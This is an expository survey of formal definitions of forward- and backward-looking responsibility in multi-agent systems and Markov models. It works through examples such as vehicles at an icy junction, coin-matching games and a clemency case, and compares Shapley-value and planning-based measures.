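# Forward-looking responsibility in multi-agent systems and Markov decision models

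## What does it mean to be responsible for something that has not happened yet?

Forward-looking responsibility is responsibility for something that has not happened yet. Philosophers have discussed it mainly for people and institutions. Computer scientists study it in multi-agent systems, where several decision-makers act in one environment and jointly produce results that none of them fully controls. Examples include vehicles meeting at a junction and a city's network of traffic-light controllers. Researchers usually model the system mathematically, then define exactly when an agent is responsible for an outcome, and to what extent. Before anything goes wrong, a designer can use these definitions to find out which components could prevent a failure, and an agent can use them to compare its plans by the responsibility each might bring. It is harder to determine whether an agent can keep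 its responsibility for bad outcomes below some limit over a long time.

### Looking forward and looking back

Much of the formal work starts from a distinction drawn by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) describes forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs holds. This means supervising a process that others may carry out. The agent has to satisfy itself that the process will bring the state about, check now and then that it still works, and step in when it no longer seems likely to succeed. It seems possible to fulfil the obligation and still fail to get the result. For example, an engineer who inspects the brakes on schedule has seen to their upkeep, even if a part then breaks without warning.

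Backward-looking responsibility comes in several kinds. Accountability is an obligation to explain one's part in what happened, blameworthiness means that blame would be appropriate, and liability is an obligation to put things right. A person can have one kind without another. For example, someone who slaps another person in mid-conversation owes an explanation, but blame would be inappropriate if a seizure caused the slap.

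A question about a future event can still concern backward-looking responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand point out that one can ask today whether an agent would be blameworthy if an accident happened next year. To answer, one imagines looking back after the accident, when nobody can change it any more. This overlap explains much of the confusing terminology in the formal literature.

Formal models capture only part of what philosophers mean by responsibility. They represent what agents can do and what would have happened had they acted differently, but they usually contain no obligations. Van de Poel and Sand also follow the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that an agent can be blamed even if it had no alternative, as long as the action came from its own capacity to respond to reasons. Most researchers who build formal frameworks accept that they are measuring something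 narrower. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, avoid the word "blameworthiness" because they leave out values and intentions. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, think that moral responsibility requires an agent to have known that its actions would or could lead to the outcome, but that this knowledge is not enough by itself.

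### Agents, strategies and chance

A small example from Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, contains most of the ingredients of these models. Two autonomous vehicles approach an uncontrolled junction in snow, one from the east and one from the south. Each can brake or not brake, and each would like to lose as little time as possible. Because the road is icy, braking fails with probability 0.2 for the first vehicle and 0.6 for the second. They crash if neither stops. The probability of a crash therefore depends on both choices:

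| | Second vehicle brakes | Second vehicle does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle brakes | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| First vehicle does not brake | 0.6 | 1 |

The 0.12 is the probability that both sets of brakes fail, 0.2 × 0.6.

The vehicles are the agents. An agent is anything that chooses among actions; it need not have a mind. A state is a description of the whole system at one moment, and the junction has three: the vehicles are approaching, have crashed, or have passed. A strategy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it can distinguish. It may involve randomness ("brake with probability one half"). A memoryless strategy depends only on the present state. Parker and colleagues use "plan" to mean a fixed sequence of actions that does not change in response to events along the way. A coalition is a group of one or more agents, possibly all of them, that choose their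 strategies together.

The simplest model with chance in it is the Markov chain, in which nobody makes choices and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. In a Markov decision process, one decision-maker picks an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of what comes next. A strategy is often called a policy in this literature. In a concurrent stochastic game, several agents act at the same time, and each state and combination of actions has a probability distribution over the next state. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, prefer such games to turn-based ones for modelling interacting agents, because real agents often have to act without knowing what the others are doing, as when neither vehicle at the junction can wait to see whether the other brakes.

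Fixing strategies reduces one of these models to another. If both vehicles fix their strategies, no choices remain, and the game becomes a Markov chain with a definite crash probability. If only the first vehicle fixes its strategy, and that strategy is not to brake, the second faces a Markov decision process in which it can choose between crash probabilities of 0.6 and 1, so the lowest risk still available is 0.6. Most measures of responsibility for systems with chance rely on calculations like these, with some strategies fixed and the rest free.

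The literature uses several variants of these models. In a parametric Markov chain, the transition probabilities are formulas in adjustable parameters. If the first vehicle brakes with probability *x* and the second with probability *y*, the junction is a chain in which the probability of a crash is (1 − 0.8*x*)(1 − 0.4*y*). Setting both parameters to 1 gives 0.12 again. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses a multi-agent Markov decision process, which has simultaneous moves and chance, but in which all the agents work for a common reward. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Baier and colleagues, in their work on games, draw the whole interaction as a tree. They group the points that a player cannot tell apart, and the player must act the same way at every point in a group.

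### Stating the outcome

The outcome is the event for which agents may be responsible, usually a bad one. It has to be defined as a property of a run of the system, because "a crash" is ambiguous until someone says when it would count. Temporal logic expresses such properties with two basic operators, "next", which concerns the following step, and "until". The formula "*p* until *q* within *k* steps" is true of a run if *q* becomes true after at most *k* steps and *p* holds at every step before that. The number *k* is called the horizon. "A crash within *k* steps" is the special case in which *q* is a crash and *p* is trivially true, and "never a crash in *k* steps" is its negation. Parker and colleagues use a version of the logic for finite runs, in which "never" means at no point before the run ends.

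The horizon hardly matters at the junction because every run reaches "crashed" or "passed" after one step and stays there. A crash within two steps is therefore as likely as a crash within one. In systems where agents keep taking risks, the choice of horizon can completely change the answer.

Some temporal logics can also express what a coalition is able to guarantee. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose control software can stop it safely with probability at least 0.99, whatever other road users do. The guarantees on the icy road are weaker. The first vehicle can keep the probability of a crash at or below 0.2 by braking, whatever the second does. The second vehicle alone can only keep it at or below 0.6, and the two together can keep it at or below 0.12.

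### Putting a number on responsibility

The idea of grading responsibility goes back to Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They set the degree of responsibility of a cause at 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In an 11–0 election, each voter has degree 1/6, because five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive. In a 6–5 election, each person who voted for the winner has degree 1. Chockler and Halpern defined blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent knew before acting. If one of ten marksmen has live bullets and none of them knows which, each bears blame of 1/10.

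These degrees need not add up to a fixed total. In a case that van de Poel and Sand take from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson, three people, unaware of each other, each pour some of a substance into a lake, and two portions are enough to poison it. No single person made a difference, yet all three seem equally responsible. On Chockler and Halpern's definition, each has degree 1/2, for a total of 3/2. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) raise a second difficulty in their survey of the field, *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*. The degree depends on the size of the smallest set of changes but not on how many such sets exist. An agent whose action would be decisive in many circumstances depends less on the other agents and arguably has more influence.

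For these reasons many later authors use the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a jointly produced gain. Take two workshops. Alone, the first would earn 10 and the second 30; together they earn 60. If the first starts and the second joins, the first adds 10 and the second adds 50. If they join in the opposite order, the second adds 30 and the first adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives the first workshop 20 and the second 40. In symbols, with *v*(*C*) for what a coalition *C* achieves, the first agent's share is

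½ [*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + ½ [*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2})].

With *n* agents there are *n*! orders instead of two, and each agent's share is again the average of what it adds across all orders. In the lake case, whoever pours second turns a harmless lake into a poisoned one. Each person comes second in a third of the orders, so each receives 1/3, and the shares add up to the one poisoned lake. The method is appealing partly because of a uniqueness theorem, which Triantafyllou and colleagues restate for their setting. The Shapley value is the only rule that distributes exactly the total, treats agents with equal contributions equally, and ties each agent's share to its own contributions, so that the share never falls when those contributions all rise.

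The theorem does not specify *v*, and the frameworks define it differently. In their games, Baier and colleagues give a coalition the value 1 if it counts as responsible and 0 otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the performance that the system would gain if the coalition switched to its best policy. Mu and Najib use the probability of the outcome when the coalition keeps to its strategies and everyone else does their best to avoid the outcome. If neither vehicle brakes at the junction, this definition gives the larger share of responsibility to the first vehicle, which has better brakes.

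### Three quantities under one name

In formal papers, responsibility for the future can refer to any of three quantities. The first is the power to prevent an outcome. In the games of Baier and colleagues, a coalition has forward responsibility for an outcome if it can ensure that the outcome does not occur and no smaller part of the coalition could do the same. On a dry road, where brakes always work, each vehicle has this power alone, because the crash is avoided if either one stops. On the icy road no coalition has it, because a crash risk of 0.12 remains even when both vehicles brake. Determining who has this power requires knowing the game, but not what anyone intends to do in it.

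Anticipated responsibility is the backward-looking responsibility that a plan could bring on its agent, worked out before the agent carries out the plan. Parker and colleagues distinguish three kinds. An agent is actively responsible if it guarantees the outcome, passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome but didn't, and contributively responsible if it is a needed member of a group whose actions guarantee the outcome. Suppose the first vehicle, on the dry road, plans not to brake. If the second does the same, they crash, and the first vehicle is passively responsible because braking would have prevented the crash. It is also contributively responsible, but not actively responsible, because the second vehicle could still have stopped. If the first vehicle planned to brake, it would have none of these responsibilities. The three people at the lake, by contrast, are only contributively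 responsible. Anticipated responsibility is either present or absent here, because their planning model includes uncertainty about the starting state and the other agents' plans but no probabilities.

Forward-looking responsibility is an expected degree of responsibility, calculated for a given set of strategies. *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2023) illustrates this with traffic lights, where a separate agent controls each intersection. A controller can bear forward-looking responsibility for the extra time drivers would wait, averaged over everything that might happen. Backward-looking responsibility would concern one traffic situation, such as a driver who waited too long on a particular day.

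Whether a paper calls its measure forward-looking or backward-looking is a poor guide to which of these quantities it computes. Parker and colleagues say that they consider only backward-looking responsibility, although their work aims to anticipate it. This is consistent with van de Poel's imaginary viewpoint after the event. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf (2024)*, which builds on their analysis, presents anticipation as an *ex ante* notion, the responsibility that an agent could incur by a choice. Mu and Najib call their measure backward-looking, but they compute it from strategies and probabilities, and it does not require a crash to have occurred. Triantafyllou calls a measure of much the same type forward-looking, while the earlier paper with Singla and Radanovic called it blame. In *Responsibility Attribution in Parameterized Markovian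 Models*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) classify their measure for Markov chains as backward-looking because they assign responsibility after observing a change in the parameters, although that change may affect only the probability of a future failure.

It is more informative to compare what each framework holds fixed:

| Work | Authors' label | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier and colleagues, on games | forward | the game | whether a coalition can rule out the outcome |
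| Parker and colleagues | backward-looking, anticipated | one agent's plan | whether the plan could make the agent responsible |
| Triantafyllou | forward-looking | all agents' strategies | each agent's share of the expected loss in performance |
| Mu and Najib | backward | all agents' strategies | each agent's share of the avoidable probability |
| Baier and colleagues, on Markov chains | backward | two settings of the parameters | each parameter's share of the change |

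The difference affects what an agent needs to know when it plans. It can work out its power to prevent a crash from the rules of the junction alone. To anticipate its responsibility, it also needs a candidate plan and a list of what the other vehicle might do. An expected degree of responsibility requires the most information, because the agent must forecast the strategy that the other vehicle will actually follow. At an icy junction with a stranger approaching from the south, that forecast may be little better than a guess.

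## Which agents have the power to prevent a bad outcome?

On a dry road, either vehicle can prevent the crash by braking. Identifying who can prevent a bad outcome is harder when agents move in turn, see only part of what has happened and need each other's help. Baier and colleagues built their account of responsibility in games for such cases. They first ask what a group of agents can guarantee before play begins, then what a group could still have changed in a particular run. They divide the responsibility among individuals only after answering both questions.

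### Games with hidden information

The model is an extensive-form game, a finite tree in which play starts at the root. Every branching point belongs to one of the players or to Nature, which is game theorists' name for chance. Players choose the branch at their own points, and fixed probabilities determine it at Nature's. Each path from the root to an end point is a run, and a label at the end point shows whether the bad outcome has occurred. The model has no payoffs because the definitions don't depend on what the players want.

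An information set is a group of decision points that the player about to move cannot tell apart. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and the bad outcome here is that the coins differ. If player 1 moves first in the game tree, player 2 has two decision points, one after heads and one after tails. Both are in the same information set, so player 2 must act the same way at both. Baier and colleagues also assume perfect recall, meaning no player forgets what they did or knew earlier.

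### What a coalition can guarantee

To test whether a coalition can prevent a bad outcome, Baier and colleagues turn the original game into a two-player game. The coalition moves wherever one of its members would move, and everyone else acts as a single opponent. The members pool their knowledge, so if one member's history of moves and information sets distinguishes two points in the game, the whole coalition can distinguish them. Without this pooling, a coalition of both players in matching pennies would not know which side player 1 had chosen, even though the coalition itself made that choice.

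The forward responsible coalitions are the minimal ones with a strategy that avoids the outcome in this contest, whatever the opponent and Nature do.

Their running example has three players. Player 1 first chooses between two modes. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each choose a side of a coin without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, Nature tosses a coin, and player 3 sees the result before choosing a side. The bad outcome is again that the two sides differ.

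No single player can prevent the bad outcome. Player 1 only picks the mode, and player 2 may never get to move. Player 3 can copy Nature's coin in mode B but has to guess in mode A. If player 1 chooses mode B, player 3 doesn't have to guess, so the coalition {1, 3} is forward responsible. The coalition {2, 3} is too, because they can agree on heads for mode A, and player 3 can copy the coin in mode B. Players 1 and 2 cannot prevent the outcome together, because player 3 makes the last choice in both modes. All three players together could, but that coalition is not minimal.

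Shapley values turn this all-or-nothing power of coalitions into shares for individuals. If the players join one at a time, player 3 is the one who gives the coalition the power to prevent the bad outcome in four of the six possible orders, and players 1 and 2 are in one order each. Player 3's share is therefore 2/3, and players 1 and 2 get 1/6 each. Adapted to this game, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 for every player, since each belongs to a smallest coalition of two. It would not reflect the fact that no coalition can prevent the outcome without player 3.

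### Power that remained during a run

Backward responsibility concerns one run that ended in the outcome. A coalition is *strategically* backward responsible if, at some point on the run, it still had a strategy that was certain to avoid the outcome, given what it knew. The strategy must therefore work from every point in the coalition's information set, not just the point the run had actually reached. The coalition must again be minimal.

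If the players end up in mode A with different coins, no single player is strategically responsible, because player 3 could not have known which side to choose. The responsible coalitions are still {1, 3} and {2, 3}. If the coins differ in mode B, player 3 alone is responsible, having seen Nature's coin and chosen the other side.

This definition can assign different responsibility to people who acted the same way. In another example, three accident victims need help and four bystanders arrive one after another. Each bystander can save one victim. Before anyone acts, any three bystanders form a forward responsible coalition, and each bystander's share is 1/4. If the first and third help and the second and fourth walk on, only the fourth is strategically responsible for the death, with a share of 1. The fourth knew that one more helper would save everyone, whereas the second could not be sure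 what the later arrivals would do.

*Causal* backward responsibility does not require this knowledge. It is defined for a run together with a strategy for every player. A minimal coalition is causally responsible if another strategy of its own would have avoided the outcome, with the others' strategies and Nature's moves on the run held fixed. If the bystanders' decisions did not depend on one another, the second bystander is also responsible under this definition, because one more helper at that point would also have been enough.

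The table shows how the three definitions divide responsibility in the coin game. In the last row, player 2 chose heads and player 3 chose tails in mode A. In mode B, player 3 would have copied Nature's coin. So any one player could have avoided the mismatch alone, player 1 by choosing mode B and player 2 or 3 by choosing the other side of the coin.

| Definition and situation | Responsible coalitions | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
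|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, before play | {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic, mismatch in mode A | {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic, mismatch in mode B | {3} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal, mismatch in mode A | {1}, {2}, {3} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Baier and colleagues intend the shares for comparing players within a row, not for comparing one row with another.

When Baier and colleagues translate the causal models used by Halpern and others into games, causal responsibility coincides with the "but-for" test, under which an action counts if the outcome would not have happened without it. They think Halpern's broader definition of a cause gives the wrong answer in some cases. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Under Halpern's definition, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Baier and colleagues hold the two equally responsible,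 comparing them to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment without knowing of each other. Which bullet arrives first is a matter of physics, and it seems odd for responsibility to depend on it. This argument is persuasive for questions about agents' choices, but an investigator who wants to know what broke the bottle may still prefer Halpern's answer.

### From single runs to the whole game

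The main technical result, Theorem 3.7, connects forward and strategic responsibility. If the game has perfect recall, the forward responsible coalitions are exactly the minimal coalitions that contain a strategically responsible coalition for each run ending in the outcome. Having power over the whole game is therefore equivalent to having had a chance to step in on every bad run.

One direction of the proof is short, because a coalition that can rule out the outcome from the start has that power at the first point of every bad run.

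For the other direction, suppose that every bad run contains an information set from which the coalition could still have avoided the outcome. Each bad run then has a first such set, and the coalition has a strategy that works from there. Under perfect recall, the first sets of two runs are either identical or never lie on the same path. The strategies therefore never conflict, and the coalition can combine them into one. Every bad run passes through one of these first sets, and from there the combined strategy avoids the outcome. In the coin game, players 2 and 3 can combine "both choose heads" in mode A with "player 3 copies the coin" in mode B because no run visits both modes.

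The combination works only because the members share information. Baier and colleagues give a counterexample in which play can reach either of two situations. Player 2 can tell them apart, but player 3, who has to respond differently to each, cannot. The two players have a strategy for each situation that avoids the outcome, but if player 2 could not pass on what they knew, player 3 would not know which strategy to follow. The coalition would then be strategically responsible on every bad run without being forward responsible, and the theorem would fail.

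Pooled knowledge is a strong assumption for machines that cannot communicate. If the two vehicles have no radio link, treating them as a single player with both vehicles' information overstates their power when one would have to act on something only the other can see.

Checking whether a given coalition is responsible, in any of the three senses, takes polynomial time in the size of the tree. For forward responsibility, the test is a zero-sum game between the coalition and everyone else, which the coalition wins if the outcome does not occur. The coalition has the required power if and only if it wins with certainty under optimal play, and efficient algorithms can solve such games. Repeating the test with each member removed in turn shows whether the coalition is minimal.

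Individual shares are harder to compute because the number of coalitions doubles with every additional player. Deciding whether a player's share is above zero is in NP, the class of problems where a yes answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence, here a suitable coalition. Computing the share is in #P, the corresponding class of counting problems. The tree can also be very large, since ten successive choices with ten options each produce ten billion end points.

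### Moving at the same time

*Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings* (Bulling and Dastani, 2013) had already defined responsibility as the power to prevent an outcome, for a single round of simultaneous moves. Its term for what Baier and colleagues call forward responsibility is *weak* responsibility. To be *responsible* without the qualifier, a coalition must be contained in every coalition that can prevent the outcome, so at most one coalition can be responsible in this sense.

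In Bulling and Dastani's main example, two drivers will crash if both drive on, and a relative of the second driver could prevent this by poisoning that driver. Each of the three people can prevent the crash alone, so the relative is weakly responsible, just as the drivers are, and nobody is responsible in the stronger sense. Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that poisoning a driver should not be a serious alternative and say that their definition has no moral content.

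The "most responsible" coalition is defined as the set of agents who belong to every weakly responsible coalition. In the example with the drivers, this coalition is empty. In the three-player coin game, it would consist of player 3, which fits that player's large Shapley share.

Bulling and Dastani also connect power to conduct. Suppose an observer learns what some agents have done and deletes from the model everything inconsistent with it. If a coalition could prevent the outcome before the deletion but not after it, its members gave up their chance to do so. Bulling and Dastani would hold them responsible for acting incautiously, whether or not the outcome follows. On the dry road, this applies to a vehicle that drives on, even if the other one stops in time. Taken literally, their definition also covers a vehicle that is known to have braked, because the crash is then impossible whatever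 anyone does next, and the vehicle no longer forms a minimal coalition. But their explanation makes clear that they mean the loss of power to prevent the outcome.

### Acting on private knowledge

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) extends this approach to several rounds and to agents who know only part of the situation. Each member of a group follows a memoryless strategy and must act the same way in all states it cannot tell apart, even if another member could, because the agents do not pool what they know.

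In one example, four community leaders have access to a king's wine. N carries 1 gram of poison and E carries 3. W carries 3 grams of an antidote that is itself poisonous, and S carries 5. One gram of either substance neutralises one gram of the other, and a surplus of 4 grams of either kills. N and E act first, then W and S. All four drop their pills into the cup, and the king dies from the 4 grams of surplus antidote.

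No leader could have saved the king alone. N and S could have saved him by both holding back, because no combination of the remaining pills reaches 4 grams. The same is true of E and S. W and S could have saved him if W had added the smaller dose of antidote and S had added nothing. N, E and W could also have saved him if E had added poison and the other two had held back. The Shapley shares are 1/2 for S and 1/6 for each of the others. N and E have equal shares, although E carried three times as much poison, because the shares depend on whether a leader's cooperation completes a group that can save the king.

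Yazdanpanah and colleagues connect forward and backward responsibility within a single run. A group is backward responsible if and only if it was forward responsible in some state of that run, provided one judges minimality in that same state. Theorem 3.7 covers all bad runs at once, so it is a result about the game as a whole.

Baier and colleagues object to how this earlier definition handles knowledge. A group counts as backward responsible if it had a strategy that would have worked from the state reached, even if it could not distinguish that state from another in which the strategy would have failed. When matching pennies is drawn as a tree, the player who moves second is therefore responsible for a mismatch and the first is not, although neither knew the other's choice. The asymmetry disappears if both choose simultaneously, which the model of Yazdanpanah and colleagues permits, but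 it returns whenever an agent actually moves second without having seen the first move.

Without pooled knowledge, checking whether a group is responsible is also harder. The problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP questions. However, the two complexity results are for different inputs, because Yazdanpanah and colleagues measure the size of a state graph, which can be far smaller than the tree of all its runs.

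### The order of decisions

Shi and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes*, assign backward responsibility to individuals rather than coalitions. They study game trees in which everyone sees all earlier moves. Their example is the real case of Barry Beach, who petitioned for clemency in 2014 while serving a 100-year sentence for murder in Montana. A state board could deny the petition or recommend clemency. If the board recommended it, the governor could grant or refuse it.

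An agent is *counterfactually* responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the run, it had a strategy that would have prevented that outcome. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is counterfactually responsible for Beach staying in prison. The board is not, since it could never guarantee his release. If the governor had to decide first, their roles would be reversed. A table of their combined choices and the results would be the same in both cases, so a definition for one-round games cannot capture the difference. Forward responsibility does not depend on the order here. Either one alone can prevent the release, but only both together can prevent continued imprisonment.

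If the board denies the petition, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the imprisonment, because neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed a different outcome. Shi and Naumov therefore add responsibility for *seeing to* an outcome. The agent must be able to guarantee the outcome from the start, keep that ability throughout the run, and take the step that removes the last alternative. The board meets all three conditions. A doctor who leaves a dying patient untreated for six days and then provides a cure does not meet them, because the patient could have died in the meantime.

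With two agents, at least one is always responsible in one of these two senses, unless the outcome was unavoidable. With three agents there can be a gap, where no individual is responsible in either sense. In December 2014, a bill before the Montana legislature proposed to let the governor grant clemency whatever the board decided. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then denied the petition, there would have been a gap in responsibility for Beach staying in prison. The board would no longer have had the power from the start to keep him there, because the legislature could have passed the bill. Shi and Naumov hold the legislature responsible for the gap itself, since it could have prevented the gap by passing the bill, and they hold the board responsible too. They prove that in any finite tree of this kind, repeatedly asking who is responsible for the gap eventually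 identifies someone, in fewer steps than the tree has end points.

On Baier and colleagues' definitions the case looks quite different. The legislature and the governor could together have guaranteed Beach's release, and so could the board and the governor. These coalitions have the same structure as those in the coin game, so the governor's share is 2/3 and the other two have 1/6 each. There is no gap, but the largest share goes to a governor who never got to act. Shi and Naumov mention a common objection to such group-based answers, that it may be unclear why people with no shared aim or means of communication should count as one subject of responsibility. The objection carries less weight before the event, when a designer wants to know whose cooperation would be enough. It is much stronger when someone has to answer for what happened. (The Montana House passed the bill in January 2015,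 and the governor freed Beach that November.)

Their own approach fails when agents cannot see earlier moves. In matching pennies, neither player could have guaranteed a match or a mismatch, so nobody is responsible for the result, for the gap, or for any further gap. Shi and Naumov argue that no definition of seeing to an outcome can work on these trees, because the same tree can represent two situations that require different verdicts.

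### States and components instead of agents

Engineers often want to know which part of a system matters, even when no part is an agent in the ordinary sense. *Responsibility and verification* (Mascle, Baier and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to the states of a transition system, a model that lists the possible states and the moves between them. Its runs can go on forever, unlike those in a finite tree. One player chooses the next move whenever the system is in a chosen set of states, and an opponent chooses in all the others. The set has value 1 if the first player can guarantee that the system meets its specification, and 0 otherwise. A state's *importance* is its Shapley value, which later authors treat as a measure of forward responsibility. The method also works for groups of states, such as all those belonging to one component. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024)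 describes a similar value for components that resolve their own choices.

In one example, a program should test a server infinitely many times and receive only finitely many wrong answers. This can fail if the server keeps giving wrong answers, or if the program waits forever after a correct one. Success requires control of both the server's state and the state in which the program decides whether to test again, so each has importance 1/2. Mascle and colleagues then add a backup server. The program's state keeps its importance of 1/2, but success now also requires control of any two of the first server, the backup, and the state where the choice between them is made. Each of these three has importance 1/6.

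For simple requirements, such as reaching a certain state, computing the value of a set of states takes polynomial time, but computing the importance of a single state is #P-complete. For requirements written in full linear temporal logic, even deciding whether a state has any importance can take doubly exponential time, which Mascle and colleagues say essentially rules out practical use.

*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) uses a railway example to show how forward responsibility differs from responsibility for a run. The first switch sends a train to one of two further switches, each of which can send it either to its destination or onto an unfinished line. Any two of the three switches can keep the train safe, so each has a forward share of 1/3. After an accident at the second switch, that switch's share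 rises to 2/3 and each of the other shares falls to 1/6, assuming the unused third switch would also have failed.

### Two limits of power-based responsibility

Forward responsibility depends only on the game, so an agent cannot lower its share by choosing a careful strategy. A vehicle that always brakes on the dry road has the same share, 1/2, as one that never does. An agent's share falls only if it loses power or others gain it. If someone disabled the first vehicle's brakes before it reached the junction, its share would drop to 0 and the second vehicle's would rise to 1. In the testing example, the backup reduced the first server's importance from 1/2 to 1/6, although the server itself was no more reliable than before.

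An agent can also give up power through its own actions. Once player 1 has chosen mode B in the coin game, only player 3 can prevent a mismatch. Bulling and Dastani mention politicians who stay away from a vote to escape responsibility for its result. Forward responsibility is useful to a designer who wants to know whether a system could still work if some component failed, or whether a group can do its assigned task. But if an agent's goal were to minimise its own forward responsibility, it would do better by making itself powerless than by acting carefully.

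The second limit is that prevention has to be certain, which is sometimes possible even when chance is involved. In Baier and colleagues' version of the firing squad, Nature decides which of ten marksmen has the live bullet, but all ten together can still guarantee the prisoner's survival by not firing. Each has a forward share of 1/10. On the icy road, no coalition is forward responsible and both shares are 0, although the vehicles' choices can change the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 1. The shares would still be 0 if the brakes failed together only once in a billion attempts.

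An obvious repair is to require a coalition only to keep the risk at or below some limit. At the icy junction, the answer then depends heavily on the limit:

| Highest crash probability allowed | Minimal coalitions able to guarantee it | First vehicle's share | Second vehicle's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.12 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 to just under 0.2 | both vehicles together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.6 | first vehicle alone | 1 | 0 |
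| 0.6 to just under 1 | either vehicle alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |

As the limit becomes less strict, the second vehicle's share goes from 0 to 1/2, back to 0 and then to 1/2 again, though its brakes don't change. A graded value would avoid these jumps. Baier and colleagues note in their survey that the importance measure extends to games in which actions have random results. A coalition's value could be, for example, the highest probability of a safe crossing that it can guarantee, which would be 0.8 for the first vehicle, 0.4 for the second and 0.88 for both together. These values would be the same even if neither vehicle ever braked.

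## Can an agent tell beforehand whether its plan may make it responsible?

An agent's anticipated responsibility depends on the plan it chooses, but the agent cannot lower its forward responsibility by acting carefully. In the planning problems of Parker and colleagues, every combination of actions has exactly one result, and each agent knows what everyone can do but not what the others intend.

### The planning model

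A state in this model is a list of facts, each either true or false. Parker and colleagues' junction example has three: vehicle 1 has crossed, vehicle 2 has crossed, and the two have collided. For every agent, action and fact, one rule specifies when the action makes the fact true, and another specifies when it makes the fact false. If one action would make a fact true and a simultaneous action would make it false, the fact keeps its current value. Every agent can also choose to do nothing.

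Such rules can be far shorter than a table listing the next state for each state and combination of actions. With 30 facts and two agents with two actions each, the table would need more than four billion rows. The same system needs only 240 rules, and many of them may be trivial.

Plans are fixed in advance. Each agent has a set of start states it considers possible, which always includes the real one.

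An agent's plan, the others' plans and the start state together determine a single run. The definitions of responsibility compare that run with others:

| Kind of responsibility | The agent has it for an outcome if |
|---|---|
| Active | its plan leads to the outcome from the actual start state whatever the others do, and some other combination of plans would have avoided the outcome |
| Passive | the outcome occurs, and the agent could have avoided it by following a different plan while the others kept to theirs |
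| Contributive | the outcome occurs, the actions of some coalition that includes the agent guarantee it, and the actions of the coalition's other members do not |
| Agentive active | it is actively responsible, and its plan leads to the outcome from every start state it considers possible, whatever the others do |

Agentive responsibility adds a knowledge condition to causal responsibility. Suppose an agent has time to press only one of two switches and doesn't know which one works the lamp. If it presses the wrong one, it guarantees that the lamp stays off, so it is actively responsible in the causal sense. It is not agentively responsible, because it didn't know the lamp would stay off. If it pressed neither switch, it would be responsible in both senses.

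For passive and contributive responsibility, the agentive versions are identical to the causal ones. These kinds involve letting something happen, so the agent only needs to know that the outcome is possible, and in this model an agent always considers the actual outcome possible. Parker and colleagues think it would be more intuitive to require that the outcome was reasonably likely from the agent's point of view, but their model cannot express this requirement.

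If an outcome occurs and was avoidable, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. The actions of all the agents together guarantee the outcome, while the empty coalition guarantees no avoidable outcome. So if agents are removed from the full coalition one at a time, the guarantee must end at some point, and the agent whose removal ends it is contributively responsible. In the Montana case, if the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had denied the petition, both would have been contributively responsible for Beach staying in prison.

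An agent *anticipates* one of these kinds of responsibility for an outcome if its plan would make it responsible in that way under at least one combination of a start state it considers possible and a set of plans for the other agents.

Before the event, a plan may make an agent passively responsible exactly when it may make the agent contributively responsible. When all three people have poured their substance into the lake, none of them is passively responsible, since two portions would have been enough. But while planning to pour, each had to consider that only one of the others might do so, which would make their own portion decisive. The same argument works in general, so a planner who checks for passive responsibility does not need to test separately for contributive responsibility.

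### Move or wait

In Parker and colleagues' example, vehicle 1 knows that vehicle 2 is near the junction but not whether it has already crossed. At each step a vehicle can move or do nothing. If only one of them moves, it gets across, but if both move while neither has crossed, they collide and cannot go any further.

With two steps to plan, vehicle 1 has four plans, and the definitions give these results:

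| Plan of vehicle 1 | Responsibility anticipated for a collision | Responsibility anticipated for never crossing |
|---|---|---|
| move, move | passive and contributive | passive and contributive |
| move, wait | passive and contributive | passive and contributive |
| wait, move | passive and contributive | passive and contributive |
| wait, wait | none | active (causal and agentive), passive and contributive |

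If vehicle 1 plans to move twice, it will collide with vehicle 2 if vehicle 2 has not crossed and also moves at once. Vehicle 1 would then be passively responsible, because it could have avoided the collision by waiting for one step. It would not be actively responsible, because vehicle 2 could have waited instead. A plan to wait first and then move carries the same risk, because vehicle 2 might do the same.

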